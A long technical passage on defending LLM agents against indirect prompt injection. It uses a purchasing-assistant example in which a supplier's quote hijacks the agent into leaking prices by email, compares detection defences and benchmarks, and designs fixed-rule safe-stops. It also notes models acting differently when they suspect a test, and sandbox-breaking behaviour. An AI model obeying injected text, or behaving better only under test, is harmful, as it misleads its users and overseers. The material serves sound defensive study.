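Without the third quote, the email would be almost inconceivable, and without the buyer's request it would still be likely. The defence then proceeds as follows:

1. It flags every untrusted text whose contribution exceeds that of the user's request. A margin, $\tau$, lets the developer flag texts that come close.
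2. A cleaning model rewrites each flagged text, with instructions to remove commands and keep the facts relevant to the request.
3. The software deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged text, since that reasoning may already have adopted the attacker's aim.
4. The agent's model chooses its action again from the cleaned context.

Step 3 reduced the average attack success rate over all the models and attacks on AgentDojo from 1.75% to 0.29%.

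Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for the calculation, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, computes them. It can score all the shortened contexts in one batch. Kim and colleagues found that models above 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those above 12 billion identified nearly all of them.

They also ran MELON on AgentDojo with models newer than GPT-4o. The table shows the highest attack success rate across three kinds of attack, and the time is relative to an undefended agent with no attack under way.

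| Agent's model | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.61% | 1.00 | 32.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 49.48% | 2.21 | 1.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 56.26% | 1.30 | 0.62% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.44% | 1.00 | 18.97% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | MELON | 74.29% | 2.31 | 0.21% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | CausalArmor | 82.47% | 1.27 | 0.46% |

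The two defences are about equally secure here, but CausalArmor is faster and completes more of the harmless tasks. The agent took more than twice as long with MELON as with no defence, so the parallel runs didn't remove the delay in this set-up. CausalArmor's developers made the comparison and had to adapt MELON's code for it.

In a harder test, DoomArena, the attacker was another language model that read the agent's conversation with a customer and rewrote entries in a shop's product catalogue to fit it. With the defence, the attack success rate against an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.87% to 3.65%, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 73.57% to 70.96%. The classifier PIGuard reduced the attack success rate to 5.57%, but the agent completed only 55.13% of harmless tasks. Kim and colleagues left MELON out because they considered it unsuitable for conversations.

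CausalArmor as designed never halts the run. Suppose the buyer asks for an order from the cheapest supplier. The supplier's name and price come from a quote, so removing that quote makes the exact order very unlikely. The quote may therefore well outweigh the buyer's request and raise a false alarm, even though nobody has attacked. CausalArmor would then only clean a harmless document, but a developer who used the same flag to trigger a safe-stop would halt a legitimate order. She would first need to measure how often this happens, because the published results don't show it.

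### AgentDoG: judging the whole sequence

PlanGuard, MELON and CausalArmor each judge one proposed call at a time, but some harm appears only over several steps, such as a contracts search followed by an email. In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained language models to read a whole run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and label it safe or unsafe. A run is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, even if the final answer is harmless. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant's hijacked run is unsafe because of turns 4 and 5.

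The training data consists of synthetic runs. For each one, software picked a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a resulting harm, and language models wrote a run that matched those choices. Quality checks discarded about half of the runs. The test set, ATBench, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs that average nine turns and use tools absent from the training data.

The smallest AgentDoG model, with 4 billion parameters, labelled 92.8% of these runs correctly, compared with 90.0% for the much larger general model GPT-5.2. The AgentDoG model caught 95.6% of the unsafe runs, while Meta's content classifiers Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught only 6.8% and 16.4%. The Llama Guard models were trained on conversations, not agents' runs, so the comparison mainly shows that content classifiers are unsuitable for checking agents' runs.

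Judging by the percentages, AgentDoG also flagged 25 of the 250 safe runs, or 10%, which is too many for a check that halts work automatically. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% on ASSE-Safety, a test set from other researchers. Liu, Ren and colleagues built ATBench the same way as AgentDoG's training data, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how it would perform on unfamiliar agents.

AgentDoG can also explain a verdict. In one example, an injection in an applicant's file led a CV-screening assistant to schedule an interview, and AgentDoG traced the decision to the injected sentences. A variant trained to classify unsafe runs correctly identified the source of risk in 82.0% of cases, but the way the agent had failed in only 32.4%. Someone reviewing a halted run could use the risk-source label as a lead, but the failure label is wrong too often to be useful.

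Liu, Ren and colleagues describe AgentDoG as a reactive monitor and tested it on complete runs, when any email the agent sent has already gone out. A developer could give it the run so far before each step that has an outside effect, but the experiments don't show how well it judges an unfinished run.

### Plausible arguments and misled judges

One objection to all these checks is that a changed argument can look consistent with the task. PlanGuard's verifier can catch an order for 400 laptops when the buyer asked for 40. But if she asked for the cheapest supplier and the call names the wrong one, or the wrong bank account, her request contains nothing to compare it with. Gong and Deng acknowledge that when a user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but can't verify the amount or the payee. They plan to use fixed rules to extract such values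 from the documents.

MELON doesn't solve this problem, because it looks for calls that the documents would cause by themselves, and the buyer did ask for an order. Zhu and colleagues note that a payment to a friend and a payment to an attacker can count as similar under MELON's measure, particularly at a low threshold. CausalArmor can report that a quote determined the supplier's name, but the quote should also determine it when there is no attack.

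The better remedy is to get the correct value from a source the attacker can't write to. The bank account should come from the company's supplier records, and the quantity from a field the buyer fills in. Ordinary code can then read the price from each quote and pick the lowest, so the model doesn't make the choice. If a supplier states a false price, these checks won't detect it, but the company can settle that as an ordinary commercial dispute, using the supplier's own document as evidence.

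Another objection is that an injection can mislead the judging model as well as the agent. The severity of this problem depends on what the judging model reads and can output.

| Model | Text it reads that an outsider may have influenced | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard's planner | None, if the tool descriptions are sound | The expected calls |
| PlanGuard's verifier | The call's arguments and the agent's reasoning | A verdict |
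| MELON's masked run | All the tool results | Tool calls that nobody executes |
| CausalArmor's scoring model | All the tool results | Probabilities |
| CausalArmor's cleaning model | The flagged texts | Replacement text |
| AgentDoG | The whole run | A verdict |

Gong and Deng reply to this objection that an attacker would have to get the agent to copy a misleading passage into an argument of the tool call, which is difficult. They add that the software would usually reject such a call because fields such as dates and amounts have a strict format. This is convincing for dates and amounts but weaker for free text such as the body of an email. It also doesn't cover the agent's reasoning, which the verifier reads too and which a hijacked agent would have written. Their experiment didn't include attacks on the verifier. A cautious developer could show the verifier only the structured fields,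 though the verifier would then probably raise more false alarms.

MELON's design relies on the injection misleading the model in the masked run, because that produces the matching call. The final comparison is arithmetic. CausalArmor's scoring model is also hard to mislead in the usual sense, because it only calculates how likely a given call is. But Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which scoring model a company used could tune an attack against it, and that an attack spread over several texts might keep each text's influence below the threshold. They think such an attack would be difficult to write in natural language.

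The cleaning model is the most exposed because it reads the attacker's text and writes what the agent will read next. Kim and colleagues assume in their mathematical analysis that cleaning works, though their measurements support this for the attacks they tried. They say that CausalArmor "should not be treated as a standalone safety solution" and recommend restricted tools and user confirmation alongside it. AgentDoG also reads everything the attacker wrote, but the injections in ATBench target the agent, so the results don't show how AgentDoG would respond to an injection aimed at it.

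None of the three checks on individual calls covers a biased comparison, because none of them inspects the answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed and found that 48 had worked through the text of the answer, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. For the purchasing assistant, code can extract each supplier's price, delivery time and warranty and compare them with the ranking. It can't decide how much extra delivery time a longer warranty is worth, but it can withhold a comparison that puts the third supplier first when another supplier is better on all three measures.

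## How often the checks miss attacks and block honest work

Every check described so far can let the third supplier's request through or stop a buyer whose quotes are all clean. A developer who wants the agent to halt whenever a check fires needs to know how often each failure happens.

### What the rates measure

Tests of agents and their defences mostly report four numbers:

- The attack success rate is, as before, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.
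- Task success without attack is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. A defence that lowers this number costs the company something every day, even if no attack ever comes.
- Task success under attack is the share of tasks the agent completes when its documents or tool results contain an injection.
- The false alarm rate is the number of harmless texts or actions that a check flags, divided by all the harmless ones it examines.

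A classifier also has a miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to flag. This is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, but a missed attack still has to work on the agent's model:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{miss})$$

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested the larger Prompt Guard 2 classifier on 210 injections placed in emails and tables. The classifier missed 117 of them, or 55.7%. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, summarised the documents, it complied with 44% of the missed injections, so about 25% of all 210 evaded the classifier and worked. With no classifier, the model complied with 41% of the 210, so the classifier stopped about two in five of the attacks that would have worked. It showed no sign of being better at catching these than attacks that would have failed anyway.

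### AgentDojo and INFUSE

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the MELON and CausalArmor results, in 2024. It gives each simulated agent a fixed set of tools. In 2026, Russinovich ran it on five open models. Attacks compromised 10% to 49% of runs without a defence and 0.6% to 7.9% with CounterSteer. On the more capable models, the other defences that reached lower compromise rates either cut task success by 22% to 89% or required retraining the model.

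A low attack success rate means little unless the task success rate is reported with it, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Russinovich rejects any defence that reaches a 0% attack success rate by making the model stop acting.

Nguyen and colleagues built the INFUSE benchmark, published in October 2026, partly because many agents now have tools unlike AgentDojo's hand-picked ones. Each agent works at a command line in an isolated container, issuing one command per turn. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system, and 56 attacks in five categories: stealing data, altering data, gaining privileges, disabling safeguards and introducing compromised software. The researchers run each task once without an attack and once with each attack that fits it.

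A language model reads the record of each run and decides whether the injection changed the agent's actions or decisions, and scripts check for traces such as a stolen file. Across 19 models and 26,220 undefended runs, the average attack success rate was 19.6% as judged by the language model and 15.4% as measured by the scripts.

The single judge, GPT-4o-mini, is unreliable on individual runs. Three people labelled a sample of runs, and GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 they considered compromised, though the sample was chosen to include many disputed cases. A majority vote of three judges from different companies agreed with people far better. On a shared set of 2,996 runs, the attack success rate was 17.6% by majority vote and 19.5% by GPT-4o-mini alone, so the benchmark's average seems roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

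Several results for individual models need the task success figures to make sense:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs hit a spending limit and ended early. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo's 16.8% was better than average, but it completed only 17.5% of its tasks without an attack. A model that can't carry out the user's instructions will often fail at the attacker's too.
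- GPT-5 fell to 26.3% of attacks, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. It often treated the injected instruction as a prerequisite and did both jobs.

As in the purchasing example, the user gets what she asked for, so a company can't detect hijacks by watching whether tasks finish.

Nguyen and colleagues compared defences by running five models with each one, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had done worst. With no defence, these attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Because of how the cases were selected, the figures below show which defences helped most but not how a typical agent would perform.

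| Defence | Attack success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Hardened prompt | 14.3% | −43.9 |
| Delimiters around everything the agent reads | 25.7% | −32.5 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| Qwen Guard as an external check | 43.8% | −14.4 |
| Llama Guard as an external check | 44.0% | −14.2 |

The hardened prompt puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeats a short reminder after every tool result. It did best, which is surprising for such a simple defense that the model can ignore. Its effect on honest work varied by model. Task success rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters lowered Gemma's task success by 18.3 points. Paraphrasing raised attack success rates by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

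The external checks performed poorly, but the evidence against them is limited. Qwen Guard, like Llama Guard, is a safety classifier for chat, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test classifiers trained on injections. For four of the models, they also ran the first three defences on only seven of the ten tasks, so the rows don't all cover the same tests.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models inside two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and 102 of them (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of that drop may be ordinary variation between runs, since they had selected attacks that had already worked once. Even so, a model's published attack success rate may not apply to a developer's own agent.

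### Attacks unlike the training data

Developers usually test a classifier on texts held back from training, but these come from the same datasets as the training texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results. He assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts and trained classifiers that read a language model's internal state. He tested them in the usual way, then again on an entire dataset left out of training.

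The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, which is 0.5 for guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one, so the classifier ranked a harmless text above an attack 0.4% of the time on the first and 8.8% on the second. The gap between the two tests was similar or larger for three other models.

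A likely reason for the gap is that most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can then get the right answer from shortcuts that reveal a text's source, without learning anything about injections. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. But when he removed 14 of these shortcuts, the AUC fell by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

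Fomin ran existing products on the same data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. ProtectAI's classifier caught 8% with 4.2% false alarms. A classifier from the company deepset caught 99.8% of attacks overall but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Fomin's own classifier, set to a strict threshold, caught 53.1% of indirect injections with 3.7% false alarms. He works for the security company Zenity and had an interest in the comparison, though he published the code.

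Model judges' results depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. With four versions of the prompt, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The version that reached 93% also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset, which would make it unusable in an office.

Biswas set the threshold for each of three classifiers to flag 1% of harmless user messages, then used the same threshold on documents to test a mistake that developers could easily make.

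| Classifier | Direct attacks missed | Scams and misinformation in documents missed | Instructions to change the task in documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught fewer than half of Biswas's direct attacks, compared with 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's own test at the same nominal false alarm rate. Both figures can be correct because the tests used different attacks, but a developer who had read only Meta's figure would greatly overestimate how well the model catches attacks like Biswas's.

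The column on changed tasks matters most for the purchasing assistant. Biswas concludes that these classifiers respond more to harmful subject matter than to the presence of an instruction, and a request to look up a contract contains nothing harmful.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Biswas put the injection at the end of each input and cut every input at 512 tokens, so the classifier may never have received the injection in longer documents. The main finding, that the classifiers miss attacks with near-total confidence, also follows largely from the thresholds, which lay between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack is by definition one that scored below the threshold, so its score had to be close to zero.

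Changing the threshold would fix some checks but not others. Biswas also used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, and it missed 80.5% of the instructions to change the task. Its AUC on them was 0.909, which means it usually scored attacks higher than harmless documents, but the threshold was too high. ProtectAI's AUC was 0.424, which is worse than guessing, and no threshold can fix that. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a check for harmful prompts that, at its default threshold, caught every example of two unfamiliar kinds of attack and none of a third. A much lower threshold caught all three with no false alarms on 2,000 harmless texts, but the developers could choose it only because they had examples of the third kind to test.

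Some detectors do work on attacks they weren't trained on, though failure is common. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector trained without one family of attacks still caught 99.98% of that family on average, with no false alarms. Every family in that study tries to extract the system prompt, and this narrow definition of an attack seems to help. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports almost no errors on indirect injections from a benchmark outside its training data.

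A stronger judge doesn't remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. *SkillHarm* (2026) studies attacks through skill files, packages of instructions that an agent loads for a task. In its tests, two recent models watched an agent step by step to block dangerous actions. On two test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% and 12% of successful attacks but blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 36% and 44% of successful attacks and blocked 26% and 14% of the other runs. Some of the blocked runs may have contained an attempted attack that deserved blocking. Even so, a company would find it hard to work with an agent that stops in about two of every five such runs.

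All of these tests use attacks written in advance, and attackers who adapt to a particular defence succeed far more often than fixed attacks do.

### A thousand alarms for ten attacks

Suppose the company's agents read 100,000 documents in a year and 10 of them are hostile. A check detects 95% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate, which would be an excellent result by the standards above. On average it catches 9.5 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000 harmless documents. The share of alarms that are real is

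$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.94\%.$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is an attack. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the company pays for 84 hours of work to confirm nine or ten attacks. The reviewer also learns that the alarm is nearly always false, and will probably start approving documents without reading them closely.

The same calculation with measured rates looks worse:

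| Check | Attacks caught, of 10 | Harmless documents flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed check | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| Prompt Guard 2, with Fomin's rates for indirect injection | 3.7 | 400 | 0.92% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, with Biswas's rates for changed tasks | 3.1 | 14,500 | 0.02% |

The first two rows have almost the same share of alarms that are real, although one check catches more than twice as many attacks. That share is therefore a poor way to compare checks, but a reviewer can use it to judge how seriously to take a single alarm.

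The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If 1 document in 100 were hostile, the assumed check would raise 950 real alarms and 990 false ones, so about half would be real. If hostile documents stay at 10 in 100,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the alarms were real. Suppliers competing for an order have more reason to plant instructions than the writers of the company's own manuals, so an alarm on a quote deserves more weight than one on a manual with the same score.

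The check is still useful as a barrier even though few of its alarms are real, because it stops 9.5 attacks in 10. But a workflow that halts on every alarm will halt about 1,000 honest runs to stop those 9.5 attacks.

### How well the main model resists

When every check misses an injection, the agent's own model may still ignore it, because developers now train models to ignore instructions in tool results. Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of such training by comparing two Llama models with Meta-SecAlign, versions of the same models with extra training against injection. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger.

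AI laboratories publish their own figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. The table gives figures from press reports for models released in 2026.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect attacks, average | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
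| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 indirect attacks in 28 scenarios, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, one attempt | 7.03% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the August update that contains the OpenAI figures. For Sol, indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. That ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests used different attacks, but it fits the pattern of weaker defenses against attacks in tool results.

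According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the 28-scenario test with the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, and it covers coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. The 0% in browsers was measured in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, so it doesn't transfer to a purchasing assistant with different tools. A test of 129 scenarios is also too small to rule out a rate of 1% or 2%.

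Attack success rates against Opus 4.8 depend heavily on the test, so quoting one without describing its test would be misleading. In the 28-scenario test, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports a success rate of 7.03% for Gray Swan's adaptive attacker in a coding environment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 in every injection test reported. But in Anthropic's agent tests, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, which suggests that resisting injected instructions and refusing a user's malicious requests are separate abilities.

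Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they stated a suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test results could also overstate its resistance to prompt injection.

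### Repeated attempts and stacked checks

The software checks each tool call and each tool result, so a run involves many checks. If an honest run has 20 checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%.

To keep the share of honest runs stopped by false alarms at 1%, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%. In practice, errors are probably not independent. If a classifier mislabels one supplier's standard terms as an attack, it will flag every quote that supplier sends. Fewer runs stop overall than if errors were independent, but the buyer who deals with that supplier can hardly use the assistant.

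Repetition helps the attacker in the same way. If a check misses 5% of attacks and someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Laboratories have measured what happens when an attacker keeps trying, so we can compare this formula with their results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface come from VentureBeat.

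| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula is fairly accurate for a few attempts but overestimates the attacker's success over many. The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the others. The average success rate is 5% for one attempt but only 10% after 20, because the attacker has broken the one weak scenario and can't break the rest. A company running the weak scenario is still exposed, since a handful of attempts is enough to break it. And 63% or 78.6% is still far too high for an agent that can send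 email.

Developers often reply that they have several layers of defence. Three layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss

$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%,$$

or one attack in 8,000, provided their errors are independent. If all three fail on the same text, they miss 5%, and the extra layers have added nothing. The truth for any real system lies somewhere in that range, and it spans a factor of 400.

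Biswas's results show that layers of similar checks can still miss many attacks. The three classifiers caught 46, 46 and 5 of the 150 instructions to change the task. Even if no two caught the same attack, they stopped only 97 in total, so at least 53 (35%) got past all three. ProtectAI and Meta built these classifiers separately, but all three are weak against this kind of attack. The Qwen judge, a different kind of check, also did worst on these attacks.

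False alarms also add up across layers. If any one of three checks can stop the run and each has a 1% false alarm rate, up to 3% of harmless documents will stop it. A second classifier of the same type may therefore add nearly as many false alarms as the first while catching few new attacks. A check that uses different information is a better choice. For instance, PlanGuard's planner never reads the quotes, so a sentence that a classifier misjudges has no effect on the plan.

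Combining different kinds of defenses has measurably reduced successful attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards lowered that only to 7.6%, but improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For Opus 4.8 in coding, safeguards reduced the rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. The benefit shrinks against a persistent attacker. After 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%.

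### Whether detection can be a security boundary

A security boundary is a control, such as a file permission, that an attacker can't cross just by trying again with different words. Many security specialists hold that detecting injections can never be such a boundary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises designing the system on the assumption that an injection will eventually get past the model, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. Russinovich objects to detectors because they "fail open on a miss", meaning that when the classifier misses an injection, the text goes through as if nobody had checked it.

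This position rests partly on the architecture, which does not enforce a separation between instructions and data, and partly on tests, in which classifiers lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar attacks and similar classifiers miss the same attacks. Another argument is that a 1% failure rate is very good for a machine part, which fails at random, but not for a security check, because attackers deliberately search for the 1% that gets through. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

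The other position is that detection lowers risk and makes attacks harder, even if it guarantees nothing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft, Google and Anthropic each combine several defences. The best evidence for this position is Anthropic's browser test, in which the same models faced the same attacker with and without safeguards. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it included the original safeguards' poor result in the same chart, which makes the other results more credible. OWASP's explanation for the low number of public incidents would also support this position, but the count alone can't confirm it.

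How much detection hinders an attacker depends on what he loses when an attempt fails. The third supplier sends quotes under its own name. If the company drops any supplier after one confirmed attempt, this one never gets 20 tries at a check that misses 5% of attacks, and its chance of getting an attack through falls from 64% to 5%. An attacker who publishes a malicious web page loses nothing when an agent stops reading it, and he can try again with the next agent that visits.

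The two positions conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Few people on either side recommend relying on a classifier alone or removing one that works. Anthropic described a 1% attack success rate as still a meaningful risk. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block forbidden flows.

The disagreement matters when a developer decides what the agent may do. If the purchasing assistant can only read quotes and write a comparison, a classifier that misses 5% of attacks is a sensible precaution, because the worst result is a skewed ranking that the buyer can check. If someone then proposes letting the assistant email suppliers without approval because the classifier catches 95% of attacks, the developer should refuse, since the assistant would still have that permission when the classifier misses an attack.

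## Stopping the workflow by fixed rule when a check fires

The developer should write the code that handles a check's result before any check flags the third quote. Each check in the purchasing assistant returns *pass*, *intervene* or *error*. An error means the check failed, timed out or returned something the code doesn't recognise.

Ordinary code, not the model, reads the check's result and picks the next step. If the check passes, the run continues. After an intervention or an error, the code can only go to the stop step, a transition called the safe-stop. The stop step has no tools, calls no model and shows the buyer a sentence that the developer wrote in advance, because an explanation written by a model might repeat part of the supplier's text. If the safe-stop only suspends the run, a person has to review the run before it can continue.

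A fixed rule makes the response to a flagged attack deterministic, but not the detection itself. Suppose a check flags 95% of attacks. With a fixed rule, the software stops all of those runs, or 95% of attacked runs. If the developer instead passed the warning to the model, and the model stopped in 90% of those cases, the share would fall to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The fixed rule prevents the loss from ignored warnings, but it doesn't stop the 5% of attacks that the check misses.

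### Which paths the graph may contain

A safe-stop works only if the agent can't reach an effect step by some other path. The workflow graph therefore needs two properties:

- Every path from the start to an effect step passes through the checks that cover that step.
- No path leads from the stop step to an effect step.

The developer can guarantee that nothing follows a stop by giving the stop step a single outgoing edge, to the end of the run. The requirement about checks needs more care because the agent works in a loop. For example, a graph could check the model's first tool call but let later calls go straight to the email tool. Every path from the start to the email tool would then contain the check, but an email sent by a later call would go out unchecked.

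A stricter test starts from the step that produced the text or action. Let $c$ be a check, $p$ a step whose output it inspects, and $e$ an effect step that it covers. The developer deletes $c$ from the graph $G$ and searches for a way round it:

$$\text{no path from } p \text{ to } e \text{ in } G \setminus c$$

For the check on tool calls, $p$ is the model and $e$ is the step that sends email. In the faulty graph, a path from the model to the email step remains after the deletion, so the test finds the mistake. A computer can run this search almost instantly, and the developer can repeat it whenever someone changes the workflow.

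The test covers only steps and edges, so an unsafe agent could still pass if the code that opens quotes could also send an email. To prevent this, only the effect steps should hold the passwords and keys for the email and order systems.

### The purchasing assistant's graph

| Step | What it does | Next step after success or a pass | After an intervention or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request check | Inspects the buyer's message | Model | Stop |
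| Model | Outputs a tool call or an answer | Call check or answer check | Stop |
| Call check | Inspects the tool, its arguments and the run so far | Read tool or effect tool, depending on the call | Stop |
| Read tool | Opens a quote or searches the contracts | Result check | Stop |
| Effect tool | Sends an email or files an order | Result check | Stop |
| Result check | Inspects returned text before the software appends it | Model | Stop |
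| Answer check | Inspects the comparison | Show answer | Stop |
| Show answer | Displays the comparison to the buyer | End | Stop |
| Stop | Shows the fixed sentence | End | End |

The effect steps are running the effect tool and displaying the answer. If the developer deletes the call check, the workflow can go from the model only to the answer check or the stop step, so it can no longer reach the email tool.

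The code that handles the checks is short:

```
run_check(check, item):
    try:
        verdict = check(item), waiting at most 5 seconds
    if that fails or takes too long:
        return "error"
    if verdict is "pass" or "intervene":
        return verdict
    return "error"
```

next_step(result, step_after_pass):
    if result is "pass":
        return step_after_pass
    return "stop"

stop():
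    show "A check has stopped this run. Please contact the purchasing desk."
    end the run
```

The second function checks for a pass and sends everything else to the stop step. A developer could instead write it to stop on "intervene" and otherwise continue. Both versions handle the two expected verdicts correctly, but if the verdict were misspelt or the reply empty, the existing version would stop and the alternative would continue.

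In the hostile run, the buyer's request scores 0.02 and passes. The model outputs calls to open the first two quotes, and both the calls and the returned texts pass. The call to open the third quote also passes, since the buyer asked for that file. The software opens the quote and sends the text to the result check, which scores it 0.9, above the 0.7 threshold, and returns "intervene". The code then goes to the stop step. By then the model has run three times, and its context contains nothing the third supplier wrote. The buyer sees the fixed sentence and gets no comparison.

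Now suppose the quote scores 0.4. The result check returns a pass, the software appends the quote, and the model outputs a contracts search. If the call check is PlanGuard, the run stops there, because the search isn't in the plan. If the developer wrote only the rule against outside email after a contract search, the search goes ahead and the run stops at the email. If she wrote neither rule, every check may return a pass and the assistant may send the prices, even though the graph has both required properties.

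When several guardrails inspect the same text, Kachuee and colleagues use code to select the most restrictive verdict, without another model to settle disagreements. In the purchasing assistant, a step should count as passed only if every guardrail at that step returned a pass.

A developer might prefer to withhold the flagged quote and let the assistant compare the other two, which would keep the context clean and still give the buyer something. In Kachuee and colleagues' tests, a block likewise suppresses one message or action without necessarily ending the run, and the model then has to continue without the blocked content. In one harmless test case, a guardrail wrongly blocked a message containing a list of departments, and the notification agent still sent its email, reporting that the data were unavailable. The email leaked nothing, but an effect step had run after an intervention.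 If the purchasing assistant continues without a quote, ordinary code should show the buyer which one is missing, and the email and order tools should stay closed for the rest of the run.

### Amazon Bedrock's intervention signal

Real guardrail services don't return the three results in this form, so the developer has to translate their responses. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* documents an interface that lets her code send text to an Amazon Bedrock guardrail without calling a model. A successful request returns the web status code 200 and a field named `action`, whose value is either `NONE` or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`. The 200 shows only that the request worked, so she gets it even when the guardrail blocks the text.

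The guardrail returns `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` both when it blocks text and when it masks part of it. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), it replaces the name Zaid with a placeholder and returns this value. That page is a draft for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, but AWS gives the same response format on its main documentation site.

If the purchasing assistant stopped on every `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` from a guardrail that also masks names, any quote that names a sales representative could halt the run. Code can tell masking from blocking because each finding in the reply has its own action, such as `ANONYMIZED` or `BLOCKED`. But one reply can contain both actions. In AWS's example of a blocked text, the guardrail blocks a forbidden topic and also marks a name as anonymised, so code that continued on finding `ANONYMIZED` would ignore the block.

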